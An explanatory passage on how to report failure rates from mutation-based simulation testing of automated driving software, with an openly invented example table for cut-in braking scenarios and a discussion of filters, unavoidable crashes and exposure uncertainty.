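A reader can interpret a failure rate on mutants only if the report explains how the tester obtained it. The table gives an invented example for the cut-in followed by braking.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Seeds | 400 harmless cut-ins, drawn at random from 120,000 km of highway recordings |
| Operator and bounds | The neighbour brakes at 4 to 6 m/s² for 1 to 3 seconds, with both values drawn evenly |
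| Filters | 450 mutants generated, 50 rejected because the road was too slippery for the braking |
| Runs | One software version and one simulator, with three runs of every seed and mutant |
| Failure rates | 1% of seed runs and 20% of mutant runs |
| Unavoidable share | In 30% of the failed mutant runs, the careful-driver model from UN Regulation No. 157 also crashed |
| Exposure | Three comparable braking events in the 120,000 km |

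Testers need to report how many scenes each filter removed and why, because the result doesn't cover those scenes. They also need to state the rule they used to decide which scenes count towards the unavoidable share. Liu and colleagues leave unavoidable scenes out of their preset tests, which is reasonable for judging skill. But an estimate of the total crash rate has to include them, since unavoidable crashes also happen on real roads.

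Exposure is usually the least certain part of a risk estimate. Three events in 120,000 kilometres give an estimated rate of one every 40,000 kilometres, but the 95% interval runs from one every 14,000 to one every 190,000. Any estimate of risk per kilometre carries that uncertainty, and running more mutants does not reduce it. If the recordings contain no comparable event, the report should give the exposure as unknown and make no claim about risk per kilometre.

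Testers can still describe how unusual the mutated scenes are. Liu and colleagues grade each cut-in test by comparing the braking it requires with how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A test counts as high-risk if fewer than 1% of those drivers braked that hard. From a failure rate for each grade, engineers could see whether the software fails in cut-ins that require everyday braking or only in the rarest emergencies.
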